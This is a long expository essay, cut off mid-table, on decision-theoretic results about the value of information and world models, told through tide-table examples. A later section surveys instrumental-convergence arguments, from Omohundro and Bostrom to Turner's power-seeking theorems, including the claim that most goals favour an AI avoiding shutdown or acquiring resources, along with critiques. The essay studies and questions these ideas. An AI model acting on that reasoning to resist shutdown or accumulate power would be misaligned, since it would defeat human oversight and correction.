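If the skipper decides before looking, she has to choose a whole row, and the best row is worth 0. If she looks first, she can choose the better cell in each column, which is worth 1 in total. Good's proof is that choosing column by column can never come out lower. Whichever row has the best total, she could still choose it in every column and get that total, and she will depart from it only where another cell is worth more. If f(j, k) is the value of act j in the column for result k, then

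Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal when one act is best whatever she reads. If a flat-bottomed punt gains its owner 10 at high water and loses only 1 at low water, the owner should sail whatever table A shows, so the table neither helps nor harms the owner.

The proof makes no assumption about what the agent wants, so the payoffs in the table could come from fishing, smuggling or missionary work. It also holds for any goal she adopts later, provided the information is still accurate then. The map therefore serves any goal, at least in the sense that an agent who adds free information to what she already knows should never expect it to make things worse.

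Others reached the result before Good. Ramsey proved something similar in an unpublished note, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986, and Savage included a proof in his 1954 book. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson to this list, a Polish logician who published two related arguments in 1931. One was about the gains a person should expect from a series of bets, given her own probabilities, and the other was about the gains she would actually make if those probabilities matched the real frequencies.

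If table A is right 80 per cent of the time, then over 1,000 tides it will have about 500 "high" entries, and about 400 of them will be correct. The skipper will gain 4,000 and lose 3,000, for an average profit of 1 per tide. If she has overrated the table and it is right only 65 per cent of the time, she will still sail on every "high" entry, but will lose an average of 2 per tide. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because it compares her prospects using her own probabilities.

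Good also applied his proof to evidence a person already has, by treating a look through one's own records as another free observation. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended the proof to evidence that changes a person's credences without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a tide gauge through fog.

### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared having some information with having none, but the skipper may have to choose between two tables. The American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for everybody. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state his theorem as the equivalence of two conditions:

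1. Whatever a person's utilities and prior probabilities, she expects to do at least as well with the first source as with the second, if she makes the best use of whichever she has.
2. The second source is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first by adding random noise.

Suppose a careless printer copies table A and flips a quarter of the entries at random, turning "high" into "low" and "low" into "high". Call the result table B. An entry in B is right if the printer left a correct entry alone or flipped a wrong one, so its accuracy is

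0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

When B's entry is "high", sailing contributes 0.325 × 10 − 0.175 × 30 = −2 to the skipper's expected value. She should therefore stay in harbour whatever B's entry is. Table A is worth 1 to her and table B is worth nothing. The tables are worth different amounts to other users, but none of them does better with B than with A.

| User | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
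| Gains 10 at high water, loses 30 at low | 1 | 0 |
| Gains 10 at high water, loses 10 at low | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gains 10 at high water, loses 1 at low | 0 | 0 |
| Smuggler who gains 10 at low water, loses 20 at high | 2 | 0 |

It is easy to prove that a garbled source is never better than the original. Anyone who has table A can toss two coins for each entry, flip the entry if both land heads, and then act as any user of table B would. Whatever their goal, they will get the same results on average as that user.

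The converse, that someone is better off with B if B is *not* a garbling of A, is harder to prove. In the simplest case, we can plot a skipper's policy as a point on a graph, with how often she sails at high water on one axis and how often she sails at low water on the other. The policies that A makes possible fill a region with no dents. If B makes possible a policy outside that region, we can draw a straight line that separates the new policy from the region. The slope of the line gives a gain and a loss for which B's user does better.

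Blackwell (1951), *Comparison of Experiments*, proves the easy direction in general, but proves the converse only when the world has two possible states. Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the general result for sources with finitely many possible readings, and proves it without that limit on readings. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) strengthens the result by holding the prior probabilities and available actions fixed and varying only the utilities. So when neither of two sources is a garbling of the other, differences in what people want are enough alone to make them disagree about which source is better.

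Blackwell's theorem describes which agents benefit from given information sources. Other theorems infer the accuracy of an agent's map from its success at many goals.

### Accurate tables that nobody can rank

Most pairs of sources are not related by garbling. Suppose the water over the bar can be low, medium or high, each with probability one third. Two tables are always right, but one gives only "low" or "not low", and the other only "high" or "not high". A fishing boat can cross unless the water is low, while a loaded ship can cross only when it is high. Each gains 10 by crossing safely and loses 30 by running aground.

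| | "Low or not" | "High or not" | Both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Loaded ship | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The fishing boat does better with the first table because it can sail on every "not low" entry. With the second, it can safely sail only on "high", since half of the "not high" tides would wreck it. The loaded ship does better with the second table, and the first is no use to it. Neither table is more accurate, so if the harbour can print only one, it has to decide which vessel to help.

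Someone with both tables knows the exact level and does at least as well as someone with only one. Accurate information is portable in the sense that adding it to a map never makes the map worse for an agent of the kind Good described. Replacing one map with another can leave that agent worse off, even when both maps are free of error.

Ranking sources by how much information they contain doesn't resolve the two skippers' disagreement, because each of these tables supplies the same amount, about 0.92 bits. In information theory, one bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question whose two answers are equally likely.

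One source can supply more bits than another and still be less useful. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world and an agent who has two actions. In the first state, she gets nothing whatever she does. In the second, only her first action earns a reward of 1, and in the third, only her second action does. One signal supplies about 0.66 bits about the state, and the other about 0.31, but her expected reward is 0.375 with the first signal and 0.5 with the second. The first signal is good at identifying the state in which her choice makes no difference, so much of its information is useless to her.

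### Accuracy scores as weighted decisions

Forecasters often summarise accuracy in a single number, which might seem to settle which map is better regardless of anyone's goals. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved a theorem that connects these numbers to decisions. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) explains the theorem with the example of Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella.

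On a wet day, Alice loses 1 if she has the umbrella and 4 if she doesn't. On a dry day, she loses 2 by carrying it and nothing by leaving it at home. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. For this decision, a credence of 0.41 is as good as one of 0.99, because both lead her to take the umbrella.

But Alice also uses her credence in rain for other decisions, such as whether to hold a picnic, and these have different thresholds. If she doesn't know which decisions she will face, she can judge a credence by the average loss it would cause across all of them. Let q be the threshold and m(q) the weight she gives to decisions with that threshold, which combines how likely they are with how much is at stake. A credence of x then has these expected losses:

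Loss if it rains = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq

Loss if it stays dry = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

If it rains, she chooses wrongly in every decision whose threshold is above her credence, and if it stays dry, she does so in every decision whose threshold is below it.

Schervish proved that every loss of this form is a *proper* score and that, apart from some odd cases, every proper score has this form. A score is strictly proper if, whatever credence a person has, they expect it to score better than any other. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) simplifies the proof and extends the result from credences to estimates of quantities, such as the depth of water.

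Some natural measures of accuracy fail this test. Suppose someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. We might measure a person's inaccuracy by adding the distances between their credences and the truth, which is 1 for the colour drawn and 0 for the others. Giving each colour a credence of 1/3 scores 4/3. Giving each a credence of 0 scores 1, which counts as more accurate even though it amounts to being certain that no ball will be drawn.

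If Alice gives every threshold the same weight, with m(q) = 2, her losses are (1 − x)² when it rains and x² when it doesn't. This is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and the spherical score puts more on those near 0.5.

These weights can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose the water is high on nine tides and low on the tenth. A cautious forecaster always gives a probability of 0.68 to what happens. A bold one gives 0.99 to high water every time, and so gives only 0.01 to what happens on the tenth tide. Lower is better on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The bold forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.102, but the cautious one has the better logarithmic score, 0.39 against 0.47.

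Different skippers would also disagree about which forecaster to trust. One who gains 10 at high water and loses 40 at low water should sail if her credence in high water is above 0.8. Over the ten tides, she would make 50 by trusting the bold forecaster and nothing by trusting the cautious one, who never makes her confident enough to sail. Another skipper gains 5 or loses 95, so he needs a credence above 0.95. He would lose 50 by trusting the bold forecaster.

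Under every proper score, a person should report their actual credence, and if that credence matches the real frequencies, no other will do better on average. Proper scores differ in which of two imperfect forecasters they rank closer to the ideal, so choosing a score requires a view about which mistakes matter. Levinstein points out that the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 chance of a house fire affects how much insurance to buy, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects almost nothing. We are also far more likely to need a credence about rain than about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd.

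Levinstein assumes that accuracy has only practical value. Other philosophers, such as James Joyce, use the same scores but think accuracy is worth having for its own sake. Schervish's theorem is compatible with both views. A purely curious person who adopts the Brier score will rank forecasts as Alice does when she weights all thresholds equally, but this doesn't show that the curious person values accuracy for practical reasons.

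### Davis on where to draw categories

If a table describes the depth of water only as "low" or "not low", where it draws the line between them affects whom it helps. Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, argues that we should draw such lines where they give the best predictions and not move them for other purposes.

Suppose someone has to guess a number from 1 to 8, all equally likely. Their best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. If they learn whether the number is odd or even, the error falls only to 5. If they learn whether it is in the lower or upper half, it falls to 1.25. Both facts rule out half the possibilities, but the second leaves numbers that are closer together.

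Davis then describes a factory that sorts blue egg-shaped objects, which contain the metal vanadium, from red cubes, which don't. The factory pays its supplier two dollars for each object labelled as an egg and one for each labelled as a cube. The engineer who programs the sorting machine also owns part of the supplier, and is tempted to stretch the "egg" category to include some cubes, even though cubes wear out the drills of the machine that extracts the vanadium. Learning an object's ordinary category reduces the expected squared error in predicting its features from 13.63 to 1.38, while learning its stretched category reduces it only to 4.12. The stretched category scores better only if the score also rewards the supplier's income.

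Davis regards this as a form of deception, since defining a label to cover some cubes misleads people as much as lying about those cubes would. People can also deceive themselves this way. A man who redefines "funny" to include his own jokes may feel better, but he will find it harder to notice that other people don't laugh at them.

Davis accepts the objection that someone has to choose what to predict. For example, cyanide and hemlock belong together as poisons only for someone who cares about human health. In Davis's view, our values determine which features we want to predict and how much each error matters, and the facts then determine the best categories. Schervish's theorem has the same structure, since we have to choose the weights before we can say which of two forecasters did better.

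How much Davis's rule forbids therefore depends on how freely people can choose the features. One commenter imagined a device that makes everyone in a room hallucinate a fire and asked whether it should count as a fireplace. It should for people who want to watch flames, but not for people who want to keep warm. Davis said we should settle such questions by asking which features matter to us, not by asking whether the manufacturer would be sad. The commenter replied that if we care about the manufacturer, his wishes are one of the features that matter.

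The rule still counts against the engineer, who is supposed to predict vanadium but has quietly started to serve the supplier. It counts for much less in a dispute between the crews of the fishing boat and the loaded ship about which tide table to print, because both crews want accurate predictions and neither is deceiving anyone. In science, too, researchers and their funders choose what to predict before anyone can score the predictions.

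Another objection is that categories also help people coordinate. A harbour authority may call any depth over three metres "high" so that every captain follows the same rule, even if 2.9 metres would predict groundings slightly better. Davis treats coordination as a separate complication.

### When information hurts

Good assumed that looking is free and changes nothing except the agent's credences. If table A costs 2 per tide, the skipper should not buy it, because it is worth only 1 to her. Wheeler describes the common Bayesian view that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves some hidden cost of learning. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions.

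Both descriptions are tempting in the case of Max, whose colleague told him how his favourite series ends. Good's proof assumes that watching the last episode has the same value whether or not Max already knows the ending. We can count the lost suspense as a cost and say that the theorem still holds, but then it doesn't cover any case in which the knowledge itself is unwelcome.

Good's agent can also ignore anything she doesn't need, which people with limited memory can't always do. Suppose the skipper of the fishing boat can remember only one table, and learning "high or not" makes him forget "low or not". His expected value falls from 6.67 to 3.33, although the new table is free and always right.

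Free information can also hurt an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible rules for how they should decide. Suppose a skipper knows that high and low water are equally likely, and that sailing will gain her 11 at high water or lose her 10 at low water. Sailing has an expected value of 0.5, so she plans to go. A stranger then shows her a tide table of completely unknown accuracy, and she reads "high". The table could be always right or always wrong, so her credence in high water now covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If she judges each act by its worst expected value within that range, sailing is worth −10 and she stays in harbour. She would also have stayed if the table had said "low", so she was better off not looking.

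This problem depends on how the agent handles her uncertainty. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) describes a decision-maker who also considers the worst case. She knows how reliable the source is and sees the full distribution of its signals, but she doesn't know how common each state of the world is. For her, any source that is better by Blackwell's standard is still at least as good, and she can rank some pairs of sources that his theorem leaves unranked.

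Other people can also react when an agent learns something. Suppose a merchant has a cargo at sea, with an even chance that it is lost. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to her and 140 to a buyer with better connections. While neither knows whether it is lost, it is worth 50 to her on average and 70 to him, so both gain by agreeing on a price of 60. Now suppose she receives a free and accurate report before they agree. If the buyer doesn't know about it, she can keep a safe cargo and sell him a lost one, which raises her expected value from 60 to 80. But if he knows she has read the report, he will refuse to pay 60, because she would accept that price only for a lost cargo. He also won't pay 100, the least she would accept for a safe cargo, because the cargo is worth only 70 to him on average. With no sale, her expected value drops to 50. Good's proof doesn't apply because reading the report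 changed which deals she could make.

A report can do harm even if everyone receives it and nobody cheats, as Jack Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Suppose two fishermen know that a storm will destroy one of their catches, and each is equally likely to lose his. A catch is worth 100, and each man's utility is the square root of what he gets. If they agree to share the surviving catch, each gets 50, for a utility of 7.07. If they don't, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. Now suppose that before they make a deal, someone announces whose catch will survive. The lucky man has no reason to share, so each man's expected utility before the announcement is only 5, and both would pay to prevent the announcement.

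Hirshleifer asked how much a community in this position should pay an outsider to tell everyone what will happen. *social value of homo economicus* (2009), a blog post, quotes his answer, "NONE", and objects that it defies common sense. The result depends on people being able to use the news only for trading. If the forecast comes early enough for the unlucky man to move his boat, both catches survive and each man has a utility of 10. *The Two Faces of Information* combines the two effects in one model of an economy and finds conditions under which free and precise public information still does more harm than good. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) proves that better information makes everyone worse off in certain competitive markets where people share risks.

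The harm to the fishermen also depends on when the forecast arrives. If they sign a binding agreement on Monday to share the catch and the forecast comes on Tuesday, they still share it, and neither is worse off for knowing which of them will catch the fish.

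## Proofs about what agents with many possible goals learn and acquire

The theorems of I. J. Good and David Blackwell start from a source of information, while other theorems start from the agents. Some of these show that an agent able to reach many different goals must have an accurate map. Others show that for most goals, it is better to keep options open, which is a form of power. Both kinds of theorem reason over large sets of goals, but that doesn't show that seeking truth and seeking power are the same activity.

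### Recovering a map from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that handles a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of its surroundings. Such an agent can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, by reacting to what it senses without any internal model.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities, so it predicts what each action will lead to.

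The simplest goals are to reach one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with a probability of 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it with a probability of at least 0.45. In general, a failure rate of δ means that for every goal up to a maximum depth n,

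P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Richens and colleagues recover an agent's world model by giving it either-or goals and watching which alternative it chooses. Suppose a pilot who steers for a narrow passage gets through with a probability of 0.7. Otherwise the current throws her back and she can try again. We don't know the probability, but we can ask her to hoist a green or red flag and then make ten attempts. If she hoists the green flag, she succeeds by getting through more than r times, and if she hoists the red one, by getting through r times or fewer. Whether she gets through on each attempt depends on the current, so her only real choice is the flag.

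| r | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |

A perfect pilot switches from green to red at r = 7. She would switch there only if her chance of getting through was between about 0.645 and 0.742, so we know it to within 0.05. More attempts would narrow the range. A pilot with a failure rate of 0.4 reveals a little less. She may hoist the wrong flag at r = 7, because its 0.38 chance of success is more than 60 per cent of the right flag's 0.62, but she won't at r = 6 or r = 8.

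If the true probability of a transition is P, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.069 when n is 100 and 0.022 when n is 1,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have a map accurate to within 0.065 when n is 1,000. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

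The proof uses only n fairly simple goals, so an agent that does well on them has learned enough, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. This strongly supports portability, because an agent can't acquire a general skill of this kind without also acquiring a map that serves other goals.

The map can still be inaccurate about rare events. If an action causes a wreck once in a thousand times, an agent with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 could treat a wreck as impossible, or as more than five times as likely as it is. This error hardly matters to someone who only wants to get through on most days, but it may matter a great deal to a shipowner with a whole fortune on board.

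The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can make perfect choices for goals that concern only the next step without those choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A pilot who only ever has to get through on her next attempt must know which passage gives her the best chance, but not whether that chance is nine in ten or one in five.

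Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage also worked backwards from choices, but they recovered the credences a person acts on, accurate or not. Richens and colleagues recover the real probabilities because they assume the agent succeeds. They don't claim that the agent consults its map or plans with it. The agent might have only an enormous list of reactions, in which case the list would contain the information.

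The recovered map also contains only predictions about a given list of states, so we can't tell from it whether the pilot has a true theory of the current. If the list leaves out water temperature, an agent can achieve every available goal without knowing anything about the temperature.

The agent also doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose the state of the harbour includes the wind and the height of the waves. To reach any goal there, the agent needs to know how the two change together. But if someone builds a breakwater, the agent also needs to know that wind raises waves, not the other way round. Comparing their result with an earlier theorem, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

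### Hidden states and uneven skill

The pilot could always see where she was, and she never chose a flag at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both conditions. If the failure rate is below one half, and the agent can handle goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

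This method needs the new limit on the failure rate because an agent that chose each flag by coin toss would have a failure rate of at most one half, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents that don't choose at random. The pilot's ten attempts can succeed through many different sequences of results. Suppose we instead let her choose between two goals, failing a single attempt or getting through several times in a row. A single failure has a probability of 0.3, three successes in a row 0.343, and four 0.240. A perfect pilot will therefore choose three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes. From these two choices alone, we can tell that her chance of getting through on each attempt is between 0.682 and 0.724.

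Strangely, the extension to hidden states applies even when an agent can't tell the states apart. If thick fog makes every position in the harbour look the same, an agent that succeeds there must still have the right transition probabilities, even though it may reach a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes explains that the goals are about the real states and have no deadline. The agent can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, so it only has to get the first choice right. The theorem doesn't show how an agent could learn the probabilities in such a fog.

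Cifuentes adds that an agent could act perfectly without knowing the underlying world if its goals were about its own observations. Gordon Worley proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience. Beliefs that are true in this sense are enough for an agent that cares only about its own experience, but a pilot who wants her ship to be on the far side of the passage, whether or not she can see it, needs a map of the harbour.

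Real agents are better at some things than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider imperfect agents whose choices depend only on their goal and their present state. They proved that for any failure rate below 1, such an agent will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. The earlier theorem still holds because it only covers goals up to a fixed depth, but it may imply little about an agent with even a few serious weaknesses.

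Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals built around a particular transition must estimate that transition accurately, with an error roughly of order 1/n + δ, whatever else it gets wrong. A pilot who reliably takes ships through the main channel must know that channel, but she may be badly wrong about the creek beside it. For real agents, then, success at a set of goals guarantees an accurate map only of the parts of the world that those goals depend on.

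### What a single goal leaves out

An agent with one goal doesn't need most of the map. When planning, it may estimate the value of a state by adding the reward there to the average value of the states that could follow, a calculation called a Bellman update. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same results in these updates for a chosen set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and value functions (which assign a value to each state).

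Suppose a fishing boat gains 10 by crossing the harbour bar at medium or high water, and a loaded ship gains 10 by crossing at high water only. Neither gains or loses anything otherwise. Two models of the next tide give these results:

| | Low | Medium | High | Value to fishing boat | Value to loaded ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 | 3 |
| Inaccurate model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 8 | 7 |

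For the fishing boat's owner, the inaccurate model is as good as the accurate one, but it would mislead her badly if she sold the boat and bought the ship. Only the accurate model gives the right value for both vessels. The fishing boat's value determines the probability of low water, the ship's value determines the probability of high water, and the third probability follows because all three must add up to 1.

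Grimm argues that agents with limited memory should use it for models that help them plan, and that this principle underlies successful programs such as MuZero, which learned chess and Go without being given the rules. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), such models can ignore anything unrelated to the task, while classical methods may waste effort on it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says more generally that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

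So an agent can be very good at predicting what matters for its goal and have a false picture of the rest. Having a variety of goals forces it towards an accurate map. J. T. Whyte's success semantics relied on a variety of ends for much the same reason.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Benson-Tilsen and Soares later built formal models of his argument.

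Nick Bostrom generalised it to any intelligent agent. He argued that some things, such as survival and resources, would raise the chances of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many agents would probably pursue them. A machine whose goal is to count grains of sand and one whose goal is to cure a disease both have to avoid being switched off. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this.

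In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the argument by counting goals. Suppose a sailor comes to a fork where the left channel leads to harbour A and the right channel leads to a lagoon. She can't anchor in the lagoon, but from there she can reach harbour B, C or D. She will stay for good in whichever harbour she ends up in.

She can rank four harbours in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and each harbour comes first in six of them. If she cares only about where she ends up, she should go left for the six rankings with A at the top and right for the other 18. So three quarters of the rankings favour the channel with more options.

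We can see this without listing the rankings. Swapping A with B in any ranking that has A at the top gives a ranking with B at the top, which favours the right channel. Swapping A with C or D gives two more rankings that favour the right. Every ranking that favours the left therefore has three counterparts that favour the right.

Turner and colleagues apply this idea to agents that receive a reward in each state. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of redistributing those rewards. If the long-run outcomes that one action can lead to include a copy of those that another can lead to, then at least as many redistributions favour the first action as favour the second. If the first action can also lead to further outcomes that could be uniquely best, more redistributions favour it than favour the second. This version applies to agents that maximise average reward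 over an unlimited future.

They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V*(s) is the total reward from the best policy starting there. The discount rate γ measures how much the agent cares about the future, since a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. We subtract R(s) because the agent can no longer change the present reward, and the fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If we pick each harbour's reward at random between 0 and 1, a very patient sailor has a power of 0.5 at A. In the lagoon she has a power of 0.75, the average value of the best of three random rewards.

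The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. A sailor who cares only about the next step compares harbour A with the lagoon itself, and random rewards favour each equally often. So an agent that thinks only one step ahead has no general tendency to keep its options open, just as it has no need for an accurate map.

Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. Similarly, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if shutdown leads to one permanent state.

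The theorem covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### Gallow's objection and the problem of counting

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list with decision theory. He supposes that we choose an agent's desires at random from all those it could have about how the world turns out. If we have no reason to think the agent would like one possible world more than another, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with fixed chances of leading to various worlds. For example, a person who buys a faster boat brings about a world in which she owns it, and random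 desires are as likely to count against that world as for it.

Gallow found three exceptions. Agents with random desires tend to leave less to chance, to preserve their desires, and to prefer choices that give them more choices later. He found no tendency towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and he thinks these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

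His result is consistent with the count of 24 rankings. The sailor is equally likely to prefer either harbour in any pair, but she is more likely to find her favourite through the right channel, because three of the four harbours are there. This is an instance of Gallow's third exception. The disagreement is about which actions resemble the right channel. Buying a faster boat makes some plans possible and rules out others, such as spending the money on a house inland.

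The answer also depends on how we count outcomes. If harbour A has ten berths and we treat each as a separate outcome, there are now 13 outcomes. Ten of them are through the left channel, so 10/13 of the rankings favour going left. Similarly, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

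A sensible reply is that the difference between one berth and another, or one sheep and another, matters for hardly any goal. But this reply relies on knowing which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it didn't seem to require that knowledge.

Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent will pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

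*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier work with a definition of power that avoids some of these problems. Each plan open to an agent gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some new ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position's set of lotteries extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

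This definition doesn't rely on counting outcomes, so dividing harbour A into berths gives the left channel no such advantage over the right. But each channel leads to a harbour that the other doesn't, so the definition doesn't rank them. Tarsney accepts that most real choices are like this, because they give up some possibilities to gain others. He also proves that no property that agents with random goals tend to pursue can rank every pair of options. He thinks we can predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

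### From optimal agents to real ones

The result still holds when agents make small mistakes, which matters because real agents are rarely optimal. Suppose the sailor's four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and she settles for any harbour within 0.1 of the best. She could then go left for up to 35 per cent of possible goals, compared with 25 per cent if she always chose the best harbour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends his theorems to nearly optimal policies.

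A more serious difficulty is that real agents don't get their goals at random. A sailor whose family lives at harbour A will go left, no matter how many rearrangements of her preferences would have sent her right. Thorstad argues about the theorem in general that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Counting rearrangements would predict behaviour only if whatever produced the agent could easily have produced the other rankings too. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

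Turner's optimal agents also choose as if they knew exactly where each action leads, whereas a real sailor may not know that the lagoon has other exits. But an agent can also know more than its success suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate map might plan so badly that it fails at most of its goals, in which case their method might not recover the map.

### Information as a form of power

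Under Tarsney's definition, free information is a source of power. For example, a skipper who can read a tide table before deciding whether to sail can still choose to sail or stay regardless of what it shows, but she can also make her choice depend on it. Tarsney notes that this result is closely connected to Good's theorem.

An agent that doesn't value truth in itself would therefore still seek it. A fisherman and a wrecker both want to know the depth over a sandbar, the fisherman so that he can cross safely and the wrecker so that he can lure a ship aground. If we watched either of them measure the depth, we couldn't tell whether he also valued the knowledge for its own sake.

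For the same reason, this doesn't show that seeking truth is seeking power. The theorems assume that the agent wants something else and derive its behaviour from that, so we can't infer from the behaviour what the agent wants for its own sake. They also apply to agents that want knowledge above everything else. A hydrographer whose only goal is to chart the coast has good reason to want a ship, money and permission to travel. If gathering information proved that a person really wanted power, her pursuit of a ship would equally prove that she really wanted truth.

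In the mathematics, too, an agent can need an accurate map without being able to gain power. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, the difference in power between those states disappears as the agent becomes more patient. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward has the same power everywhere, so it can't gain any by moving, but it still needs an accurate map to succeed at many goals. The sailor at the fork, by contrast, can gain power by choosing the channel with more options, even if she knows almost nothing about the harbours beyond it.

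The power in these theorems also needn't be power over people. A skipper who reads a tide table can carry out more plans without reducing what her neighbours can do. An admiralty that bought up every copy would gain power over them, but this wouldn't make the table more accurate.

Someone who wants information only as a means won't give up anything to get information that can't improve any of their choices. For example, they won't give up an afternoon of fishing to learn whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs, unless they can bet on the answer.

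## Simulations and experiments on whether learned maps carry over to new goals

An agent that can reach many different goals must have an accurate map, at least of the parts of the world those goals depend on. The theorems behind this claim don't explain how an animal, a person or a computer program would learn such a map. Researchers have studied this by letting a learner form a map for one purpose, or for no purpose, and then giving it a new task.

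### Fitness beats truth

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that evolution has given us perceptions that are useful but mostly false. He compares them to the icons on a computer desktop. Two files may appear in the same folder even though the machine stores them in different places, and the folder is useful because it hides this.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains Hoffman's argument with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs fail if the water is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose there are 11 levels of salt, and a frog sees each pool as either red or green. One frog's colours depend on how salty the pool is, and another's depend on the payoff, meaning how well its eggs would survive there.

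| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for eggs | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
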